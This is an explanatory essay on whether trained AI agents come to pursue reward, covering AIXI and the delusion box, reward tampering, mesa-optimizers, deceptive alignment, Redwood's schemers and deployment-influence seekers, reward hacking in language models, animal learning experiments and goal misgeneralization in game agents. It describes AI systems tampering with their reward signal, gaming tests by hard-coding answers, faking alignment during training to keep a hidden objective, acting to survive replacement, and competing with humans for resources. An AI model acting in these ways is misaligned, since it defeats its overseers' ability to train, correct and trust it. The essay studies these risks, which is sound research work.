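AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, pursues only reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It discards the programs that don't fit its history so far and picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but researchers have run simplified versions on small games.

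AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, and its only goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would therefore find ways to control its reward channel and stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to change anything that passes through. An agent that maximizes reward can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into its own brain. This is why an agent's interference with its own reward, also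 known as reward tampering, is called *wireheading*.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume a perfect reward of 1 in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

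P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches by the time P passes 67%, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time P passes 91%. Ring and Orseau make the important assumption that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident.

Of the four agents compared, the reward-seeking agent is not the only one that uses the box. An agent that seeks a particular observation can program the box to show it that observation, and an agent that wants to predict its percepts correctly can program a predictable sequence. Only the agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone in the long run, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. The weakness therefore comes from scoring what the agent perceives instead of what happens in the world.

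Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. Once the box delivers a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something replaces the program that operates the box. In the simple case they analysed, where only one replacement program is possible, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They present these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

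*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent set its own reward to about 10^16. That reward is so large that nothing else on the grid is worth collecting.

### Finding out where reward comes from

A real learner would start without a description of its reward channel, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced one would investigate the channel. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

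The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward is 1, that rules out the first hypothesis but not the second, and from then on the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent must give up one step of work to run the test. If the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for every later step. This gain exceeds the lost reward only if more than 150 steps remain, so an agent that plans 100 steps ahead wouldn't run the test.

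Cohen and Hutter also argue that such an agent would never finish protecting its camera, because more energy could always reduce the remaining risk a little, and that it would therefore compete with humans for energy. That conclusion needs further assumptions, for instance that the agent could win the competition. Even the first step assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis. Cohen accepts that an agent that has seen only chess boards would probably have one, because "the world is a chess board" is a much shorter description than one that includes a computer and a memory cell.

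Designers could also change how the agent handles uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that values each plan by the worst forecast among its plausible hypotheses. If one hypothesis is that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, the agent assigns a low value to taking over the keyboard where they type the reward, so it has no reason to try.

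Another option is to change what a planner scores. Suppose a robot considers rewriting its reward program to output 1,000 at every step. A planner that scores plans by the reward it expects to receive will rate this one very highly. If the planner instead predicts what will happen in the house and scores those events with the current program, it will predict a robot standing on a dirty floor and score the plan zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses diagrams of cause and effect to examine the incentive to tamper. Its partly real example comes from a version of *Super Mario* in which a certain series of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game.

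### Reward as a shaping force

All these agents maximize expected reward because their inventors defined them that way. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training by reward usually won't produce such an agent. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO, which don't build a model of the environment to plan with.

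Turner defines a reward optimizer strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, someone who would take the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza is a reward optimizer with respect to pizza.

Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a reward button after each success. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which probably involved rubbish, bins and arms. It doesn't create a thought about the button. The robot may later learn what the button does, and may even realize that pressing it would make the robot press it more. But the robot has learned to care about rubbish, and if it pressed the button all day, it would leave a lot of rubbish on the floor. Turner therefore expects a reflective agent to avoid the button, much as people avoid a drug that they believe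 would change what they care about.

Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that want reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

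This reply shows that the objection fails as a proof, but it doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely, and evolution is a single example. The asymmetry between correct and mistaken rewards also remains, because nothing the designers add can separate reward from itself, while adding a second red object is enough to separate red objects from the reward.

### What the update rule can reach

Turner's reason for discounting that asymmetry is that a learner has to try something before reward can strengthen it. We can check this against the update rule. Take a choice between an action worth R and an action worth nothing, and let p be the probability of the valuable one. For the simple two-action policy described earlier, with a step size of 1, the average push on the valuable action's preference is

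p(1 − p)R.

Here p is how often the policy tries the action, and (1 − p)R is the size of the push when it does. If the policy tries an ordinary action half the time and its reward is 1, the average push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Tampering with the reward might yield a reward of 100, but if the policy tries it once in a million times, the average push is only about 0.0001. The ordinary action's average push is 2,500 times as large, despite its smaller reward.

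Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms eventually find the best policy, but Turner argues that these theorems don't apply here because they require far more exploration than any real agent does. The numbers support his argument. A learner that could follow the exact average update would slowly become more likely to tamper, and would settle on tampering after roughly 5,000 updates. But if it had to learn from its own attempts, one per update, there would be a 99.5% chance that it had never tampered by then.

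If the policy does tamper, the first success raises its preference for tampering by almost 100, which the average doesn't show, and from then on it tampers practically every time. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. Some training methods also make this change more gradual. PPO usually limits the change in an action's probability to about 20% per update, so going from one in a million to near certainty would take some 76 such increases in a row.

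The formula also treats each action separately, but in a neural network, an update that strengthens one action changes parameters that affect others. A network that has learned to fool one sensor may become more likely to fool another that it has never tampered with. So p can rise above one in a million even if the policy has never tried the action.

### Planners, including ones that nobody designed

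The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that plans. A robot might read in a manual that touching a certain plate produces a reward of 100. If it scores its plans by predicted reward, it will drive to the plate on its first day, even though no earlier success has strengthened the habit. Turner agrees that AIXI would behave this way and says that what matters is probably how much of its computation an agent uses to search for plans.

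A planner still needs a goal. A robot that scores plans by how clean the floor will be can read the same manual and ignore the plate. People also plan, and most don't arrange their lives around stimulating their reward systems. Cohen doesn't think this tells us much about machines, because people are born with some of their drives rather than learning them all from reward.

Critics of Turner have also pointed out that a model-free method can train a network that does its own learning and planning. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to choose left. If the experimenter stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left forever. A network with memory can be trained in the same way, except that the experimenter shows it the rewards it has received and swaps the levers every so often. After training,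 with its parameters frozen, this network will choose the wrong lever a few times after a swap and then switch. It fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent much better, since it responds when its actions start to have different effects.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, give a more general reason to expect this. They prove that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The proof covers fully observable environments with finitely many states. A model-free training method is therefore little evidence that the trained network lacks a model.

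The lever example shows that model-free training can produce behaviour that tracks reward closely, which is enough to refute any argument that relies only on the form of the update. It doesn't show that the network wants reward. The network could be estimating which lever gives reward, or it could be following a crude rule such as "after five zeros, switch". It also responds to a reward that it can see, whereas a language model usually receives a single reward after its work is finished, so the reward can't guide it in the same way.

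### An optimizer inside the policy

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied trained systems that plan. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designers did the searching. Likewise, a trained policy could be a collection of good habits for which the training algorithm did all the searching. If the policy also does some searching itself, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*.

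Training may produce a policy that searches for actions that serve an objective, because a very varied task presents more situations than a policy could store separate responses for. A general search procedure plus an objective may take up less of the network than a long list of stored responses, and it can handle situations that never came up in training. But searching takes time at every step, so training that penalizes slow policies favors stored responses.

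The reward scores only the policy's output, so it constrains the mesa-objective only as far as that objective affects behaviour in training. The vacuum robot might contain a route planner whose objective is to reach the front door. This would be worse than a front-door habit if someone blocked the hall, because the robot would find its way to the wrong place through the garden, when a habit might have left it stuck.

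Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a mesa-optimizer that understands it is in training. If it acted now on an objective that differs from what the reward favours, the training algorithm would change that objective. The mesa-optimizer could instead earn high reward for now to keep its objective, and act on it later. They called this *deceptive alignment*. It requires much more than a planner inside the network, since the system must also know about its training and care about what happens afterwards.

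The idea of mesa-optimization is compatible with the other predictions because it concerns how a policy pursues a goal, not which goal it pursues. A mesa-objective could be reward, the front door or the goal the designers intended.

### Goals that track selection

If a system could pursue reward because reward-seeking does well in training, it could pursue other things for the same reason. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sorts these goals by their place in a chain of causes. A system could aim at any link in this chain. An action leads to reward, reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action, reinforcement affects which behaviour survives into the deployed system, and a deployed system can affect the world for a long time.

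A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for its current attempt at a task. The post uses "reward" loosely here, so the term includes a system that aims at the score a reward model would give.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants the return that training will credit to the action it is taking. When a language model gets one reward at the end of a task, this is the same as wanting that reward. The two can differ when overseers credit actions separately. Suppose a tidy plan leads to a final reward of 10 and a messy plan to 10.5, but an overseer adds 1 to the planning step's credit for tidiness. A system that wants the final reward chooses the messy plan, while a return-on-the-action seeker chooses the tidy plan because its planning step is credited with 11.

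A *deployment-influence seeker* aims to be the system the company ends up using. It will usually earn high reward along the way, but will give up reward if earning it would get the system withdrawn.

Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers from two other possibilities. A *schemer* also wants to be deployed, but only as a means to something it can do afterwards, as in deceptive alignment. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. All of these can do about equally well in training, so the underdetermination argument applies to them too.

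The post gives two reasons to expect fitness-seekers. Each has a single goal that applies in every task, so training can repeatedly strengthen that goal. A schemer also has to reason that earning reward now will help it later. If training never requires that step, it may disappear and leave only the pursuit of reward or deployment. This is plausible, but nobody knows how strongly training favours simple goals, and the post says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Real systems could also mix several of these motives.

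### Does reward hacking refute Turner?

Language models often hack their rewards, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program. Many people took this as evidence that the models had come to pursue reward after all. Turner replied in a later essay that they were confusing two kinds of behaviour, both called "reward hacking".

Turner calls it reward optimization when a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, and specification gaming when it finds an unintended solution that happens to score well. Hard-coding the answers to a test is specification gaming, which his 2022 argument was not about. He traces the confusion to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which discussed both under the heading of reward hacking, with cases such as a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language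 Models?* (2025) similarly separates tampering from other reward hacking. It points out that better-written rewards help against loopholes, while tampering calls for a design in which the agent can't reach its own reward signal.

Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model, after training on a series of less serious forms of cheating, rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. He counts the low rate as evidence for his view, but says researchers can't yet test reliably for reward optimization that involves no tampering. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" to mean doing well, repeating what its training text says about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or pursuing it for its own sake.

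Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he assumed that a learner acquires its main values before it knows what reward is, as children do. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. The probability of a reward-focused line of thought in the update rule may therefore be far above one in a million from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. A system would count as evidence against this prediction only if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

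His answer is fair to what he wrote in 2022, but his condition is hard to meet. Suppose a model works out what its grader will like and writes exactly that, whatever the user asked for. If it doesn't interfere with the reward signal, it doesn't meet Turner's condition, yet Redwood Research would call it a reward-seeker. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. It is still an open question whether beliefs about the grader guide what a model does, and researchers have begun to measure this in language models.

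### A house where the goals come apart

All of these goals fit the training data, so only a situation unlike training can distinguish them. Suppose a test house has the dock in the kitchen and the front door at the other end. The contact on the dock is broken, so docking earns no reward, but a metal plate in the hall triggers the full reward. The robot knows all of this, as well as what the engineers will do with the results.

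The table gives the place each robot would drive to. A visit to the dock while engineers are checking is weak evidence of success, because a robot that only wants to stay in use would go there too. Turner's prediction is less specific than the others because it doesn't give a single destination. It mainly rules out the plate, provided the robot never earned reward from such a plate in training.

| What the robot pursues | Engineers keep the robot with the most reward | Engineers scrap any robot that touches the plate | A customer owns the robot, and rewards and checks have ended |
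|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Dock | Dock | Dock |
| Reward on the episode, or return on the action | Plate | Plate | Unclear; perhaps the plate, if it acts as though still in training |
| Influence in deployment | Plate | Dock | Wherever keeps it in use, probably the dock |
| A long-term aim of its own (schemer) | Plate | Dock | Wherever serves that aim |
| The front door, through an inner optimizer that doesn't hide its objective | Front door | Front door | Front door, by a new route if necessary |
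| Things that reward strengthened in training (Turner) | Dock or front door | Dock or front door | Dock or front door |
| A patchwork of habits (kludge) | Wherever familiar cues lead | Wherever familiar cues lead | Wherever familiar cues lead |

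## Animal experiments on reward, punishment and goals

The robots in the test house are imaginary, but psychologists have run comparable tests on animals for more than a century. When food makes a rat press a lever more often, the rat may want the food, or it may only have formed a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. As long as the rat is hungry and pressing produces food, its behaviour looks the same either way. Experimenters have found several ways to tell the two explanations apart.

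### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes whose doors opened when the cat performed a certain action, such as turning a button. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, summed up his findings as the *law of effect*. Under this law, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. He expected that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened the door one second later, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

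Thorndike held that satisfaction only strengthened the bond between situation and response, and was not part of what the animal learned (Hearst, 1999, *After the Puzzle Boxes*). In his view, the cat came to "feel like" turning the button without coming to expect food. Policy-gradient training likewise leaves the policy with no record of its rewards.

Thorndike also thought the process was automatic. In one experiment he asked people which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot on it. People who insisted they were judging length still came to choose the card with the inkblot more often. Researchers now question whether people in such experiments are unaware of what they are doing.

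Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) discusses the objection that this definition is circular, because we learn what satisfies an animal by seeing what it learns to do. The trivial reward function has the same defect. An experimenter can avoid the circularity by showing in one task that a rat works for sucrose, and then predicting that the rat will learn a different task when rewarded with sucrose.

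Satisfaction is a proxy for survival, and what satisfies an animal isn't always good for it. Thorndike gave overeating and alcohol as examples, and noted that things useful in moderation often keep satisfying well past that point.

### What punishment does

Around 1930 Thorndike tested whether punishment is the reverse of reward. He let chicks choose among three alleys. One led to a minute with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement. Chicks chose the rewarded alley more often afterwards, but confinement had little effect on their later choices. He also had people guess answers for long lists of words. They repeated answers he called "right" but didn't drop the ones he called "wrong". Thorndike then withdrew the second half of his law of effect, which said that punishment weakens the behavior it follows.

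Hearst points out several weaknesses in these tests. After confinement, chicks often refused to enter any alley, and Thorndike left those trials out, which hid some of the punishment's effect. Half a minute alone is a mild punishment compared with a minute of food and company. And a person who hears "wrong" still doesn't know which answer is right, just as punishing one of three actions in the policy-gradient example raised both of the others equally.

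B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the next generation, wanted definitions that didn't assume an answer. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he called a stimulus a positive reinforcer if presenting it strengthens the behaviour before it, and a negative reinforcer if removing it does. Punishment is then one of two procedures:

| | Present it | Remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcer (food) | Reinforcement | Punishment |
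| Negative reinforcer (electric shock) | Punishment | Reinforcement |

Negative reinforcement is not punishment, although people often confuse them. A rat presses a lever more often when pressing stops a shock. Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto contrast Skinner's definition of punishment with a functional one, which counts a consequence as punishment only if it makes the preceding behaviour less frequent. A speeding fine that doesn't slow anyone down is punishment by Skinner's definition but not by the functional one.

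Skinner then asked whether punishment reverses the effect of reinforcement. If it does, a rat that is shocked for its first few presses after the food stops should make fewer presses in total before giving up. In the experiment, rats pressed less while the punishment lasted, but then sped up and eventually made as many presses as they would have made without it. Skinner proposed that shocks make the lever unpleasant to approach, so turning away brings relief, which reinforces turning away without weakening the rat's tendency to press.

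Later experimenters found that increasing only the intensity of a shock could change its effect from a brief pause with full recovery to a complete stop in the punished behavior. Skinner accepted that severe punishment could be quite effective, but still advised against it because of its emotional and social side effects. His early results still show that testing too soon can mislead, because an animal that is still avoiding punishment may seem to have lost the tendency altogether.

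### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in 1930 that was harder to reconcile with the law of effect. UCF's *Psych in Real Life* describes three groups of hungry rats in a maze. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found none until day 11. Each rat ran the maze once a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

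Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. If food only strengthened the responses that came before it, one meal should have had a small effect and should have strengthened that day's wrong turns as well as the right ones. A defender of Thorndike could reply that leaving the maze each day was itself a small reward, but that doesn't explain why performance improved so suddenly after one meal.

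Reward can therefore change how an animal uses its knowledge, as well as what it knows. A rat with a mental map of the maze is like the goal-based taxi when the taxi receives a new address.

### Making the food unpleasant

The rats in the maze used what they knew once food appeared, but this doesn't tell us whether a rat that has learned an action through reward is still acting for the sake of the reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this with a procedure called *outcome devaluation*:

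1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also received another food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. Without letting the rats press, the experimenters made some of them ill after eating the pellets and others ill after eating the free food. Each rat developed an aversion to the food that had preceded its illness.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food.

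The rats that had turned against the pellets pressed less than those that had turned against the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference. The test had to be run without pellets, because if pressing had still produced them, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something unpleasant. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

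Thorndike's bond between lever and pressing can't explain this result, because nothing had weakened the bond. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on the current value of its outcome, and a *habit* if the situation triggers it regardless of that value.

Longer training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In further experiments, which Adams published in 1982, rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing it after the devaluation, even though they no longer wanted the pellets. The feeding schedule also matters. If more pressing brings more food, rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value. If food becomes available only after some time has passed, extra presses bring little more food, and habits form more easily.

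A well-trained rat and a lightly trained one can thus have learned different things, even though both press the same lever for the same pellets. Someone who watched only the training sessions could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the rat that pressed more was more eager for food.

Even goal-directed rats have to learn what an outcome is worth. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed that animals learn an outcome's value by consuming it, a process they called incentive learning. In one test, rats learned two actions that produced different outcomes, and the experimenters let them try one of the outcomes while they were very thirsty. When the rats were very thirsty again, they favoured the action that had produced that outcome. Extra thirst alone did not update the value of the other outcome, which they had not tried in that state.

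Devaluation experiments distinguish goals from habits, but they can't settle the dispute about reward-seeking because they don't distinguish an external goal, such as food, from an internal reward, such as the pleasure of eating it. Illness spoils both, so a rat that wants either one will press the lever less.

### When trained animals drift

In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Keller and Marian Breland, who had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows and advertisements, reported failures of a different kind. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one portion of food. A pig did this quickly at first, but over several weeks it began dropping the coins, pushing them along with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and it didn't get enough to eat. Making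 the pig hungrier made the problem worse.

A raccoon learned to put one coin in a metal box, though it had some trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. In another display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide. About a fifth of them started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, although this never earned them food.

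The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash theirs, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. In each case, a behaviour the species naturally uses to get food displaced the one the trainers had rewarded.

Drifting lost these animals food, so they weren't hacking their rewards. The pigs' behaviour got worse in the same situation in which they had learned the task, while the rewards still favoured carrying the coins. Thorndike had partly allowed for this when he wrote that responses differ in how readily they connect with a situation, but the Brelands concluded that trainers also need to know a species' instincts and evolutionary history. They picked their cases from a large number of failures and ran no control groups, so their paper shows that drift happens but not how common it is.

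### Learning from errors in prediction

Learning also depends on what an animal already expects. The psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented that cue together with a new one, always followed by the same outcome. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, an effect called *blocking*.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it in the 1970s with a rule for how the strength V of each cue changes on each trial:

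ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

λ is the strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a bright light and a faint tone both precede food, λ is 1, both cues start at 0, and αβ is 0.3 for the light and 0.1 for the tone. The first error is 1, so the light rises to 0.3 and the tone to 0.1. The next error is 0.6. With more trials, the light approaches 0.75 and the tone 0.25. If the light had reached 1 before the tone first appeared, the error would have been 0 and the tone would have gained nothing.

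The rule therefore predicts how much credit each of two cues gets when they always occur together, which the rewards alone do not determine. If the vacuum robot learned this way, and the front door was easier to notice than the dock, the door would get most of the credit.

The rule has no place for time within a trial. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to a sequence of states, in a method called temporal-difference learning. The *reward prediction error* is

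δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is now the expected discounted reward from state *s* onwards. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by juice worth 1, with γ = 0.9. For a fully trained animal, the state with the light on is worth 1, and we can treat the state before it as worth 0. The error is 0.9 when the light comes on, 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives, and −1 if the juice doesn't come.

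Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of recorded neurons that behaved this way at 55 to 80%. Other researchers later found that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons in rats could undo blocking, which is evidence that the signal drives learning and doesn't merely accompany it.

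Several newer findings don't fit the simple version:

- Dopamine release can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the theory can accommodate this if value rises more and more steeply near the goal.
- Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, during learning that involved no reward.
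- In one part of the striatum, according to *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), dopamine matched an error based only on the stimulus, not on everything the animal could use to predict reward.

The time between rewards can affect how much an animal learns from each one. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone preceded sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this, excluding two that never did, compared with 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart. The total training time was about the same, so nine tenths of the trials at the shorter interval had apparently made no difference. Mice that learned to expect a shock showed the same pattern.

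One could give a temporal-difference model a learning rate that grows with the time between rewards, but the standard theory doesn't predict this. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for the reward's likely cause. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a related model, ANCCR, in which dopamine signals that an event may be a cause of reward, not that a prediction was wrong.

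### How far the comparison with machines goes

Dudhabhate and Costa defend the general principle that animals and machines both learn from the difference between what they predict and what happens. Temporal-difference learning has trained programs to play backgammon at master level, and researchers have found dopamine signals that resemble the prediction errors it uses, in several species and with several recording methods. The distinction between goal-directed action and habit also corresponds reasonably well to the one between an agent that plans with a model and an agent that repeats stored responses.

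The comparison is weaker if it treats an animal as a blank network that learns from a single reward signal. The findings on neutral cues suggest that even the dopamine signal carries more than reward, and the Brelands rejected the assumptions that animals arrive in the laboratory as blank slates and that any response is about equally easy to attach to any stimulus. A language model isn't blank either when its developers start to reward it, but the habits it learned from text aren't instincts, and we can't predict from experiments on pigs which of those habits will resurface.

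A rat sees and tastes a food pellet, so an experimenter can change what the pellet is worth to it. A policy trained by policy gradients may never perceive its reward, so a devaluation test has to change the value of something it can perceive, such as a coin or a dock. The older theory of animal learning can be useful even if brains and networks don't match closely. For example, researchers have used an associative-learning model to predict artificial agents' preferences.

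## Experiments with small trained agents

Researchers can run the vacuum robot's test on real networks in video games. They train an agent on levels where two goals always coincide, then test it on new levels where the goals require different behavior. The reward in training is correct, so a badly written formula or a faulty sensor can't explain the result. Most of these networks also start with random parameters, so unlike the Brelands' pigs, they have no instincts, although a network's design can make some things easier to learn than others.

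### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

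The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin may have had some influence on the agent's behavior.

An agent that heads for the end of the level might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

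The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates the expected return from what is on the screen and helps to update the policy. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin had no clear effect. Its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, although the policy had learned to move right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

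Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further. The 100,000 original levels varied in layout and difficulty, which is probably why the agent could handle new ones. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more levels of the same kind could not have taught the agent to distinguish the two. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent generalized correctly after it kept learning on the test levels without receiving any reward information there.

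### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The agents did better in the test as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

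In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to follow colour or shape, which the training mazes did not distinguish.

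The keys-and-chests game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so doing well depended almost entirely on finding keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

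Marklund and colleagues' courier robot kept its parcel because its designers had mistakenly rewarded it for doing so. The agent in this game learned to collect keys without being rewarded for it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it did so because keys were a more frequent sign of progress than open chests.

To separate these failures from plain incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' test for agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but a goal still explains its behaviour better than a simple rule does. On a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from an agent, compared with 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, they constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For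 CoinRun and the other games, the evidence for a goal is that the agent is visibly skilled at getting to the wrong place.

### When the agent can see that it is losing

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. In one of its examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for a correct sphere, loses reward for a wrong one, and can see its rewards. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

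Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed the bot too, and its score kept falling further below zero. An agent that did nothing, or moved at random, would usually have scored 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, a failure of ability that did much less damage.

This agent came from another research project, and nobody had designed it to fail. It is also a useful case for the dispute about reward-seeking. An agent that chose its actions by the reward it expected would have stopped following the bot after a few losses. This agent could observe its losses and kept following. But following the bot had always earned reward in training, so the agent had never needed to use the reward signal to decide whether to follow. An agent trained with a mixture of good and bad guides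 might well have learned to use the signal that way.

An agent's own success can also take it outside the situations it trained in. In a grid world with apples and monsters, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward, but each shield destroys one monster that runs into the agent and is used up in the process. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

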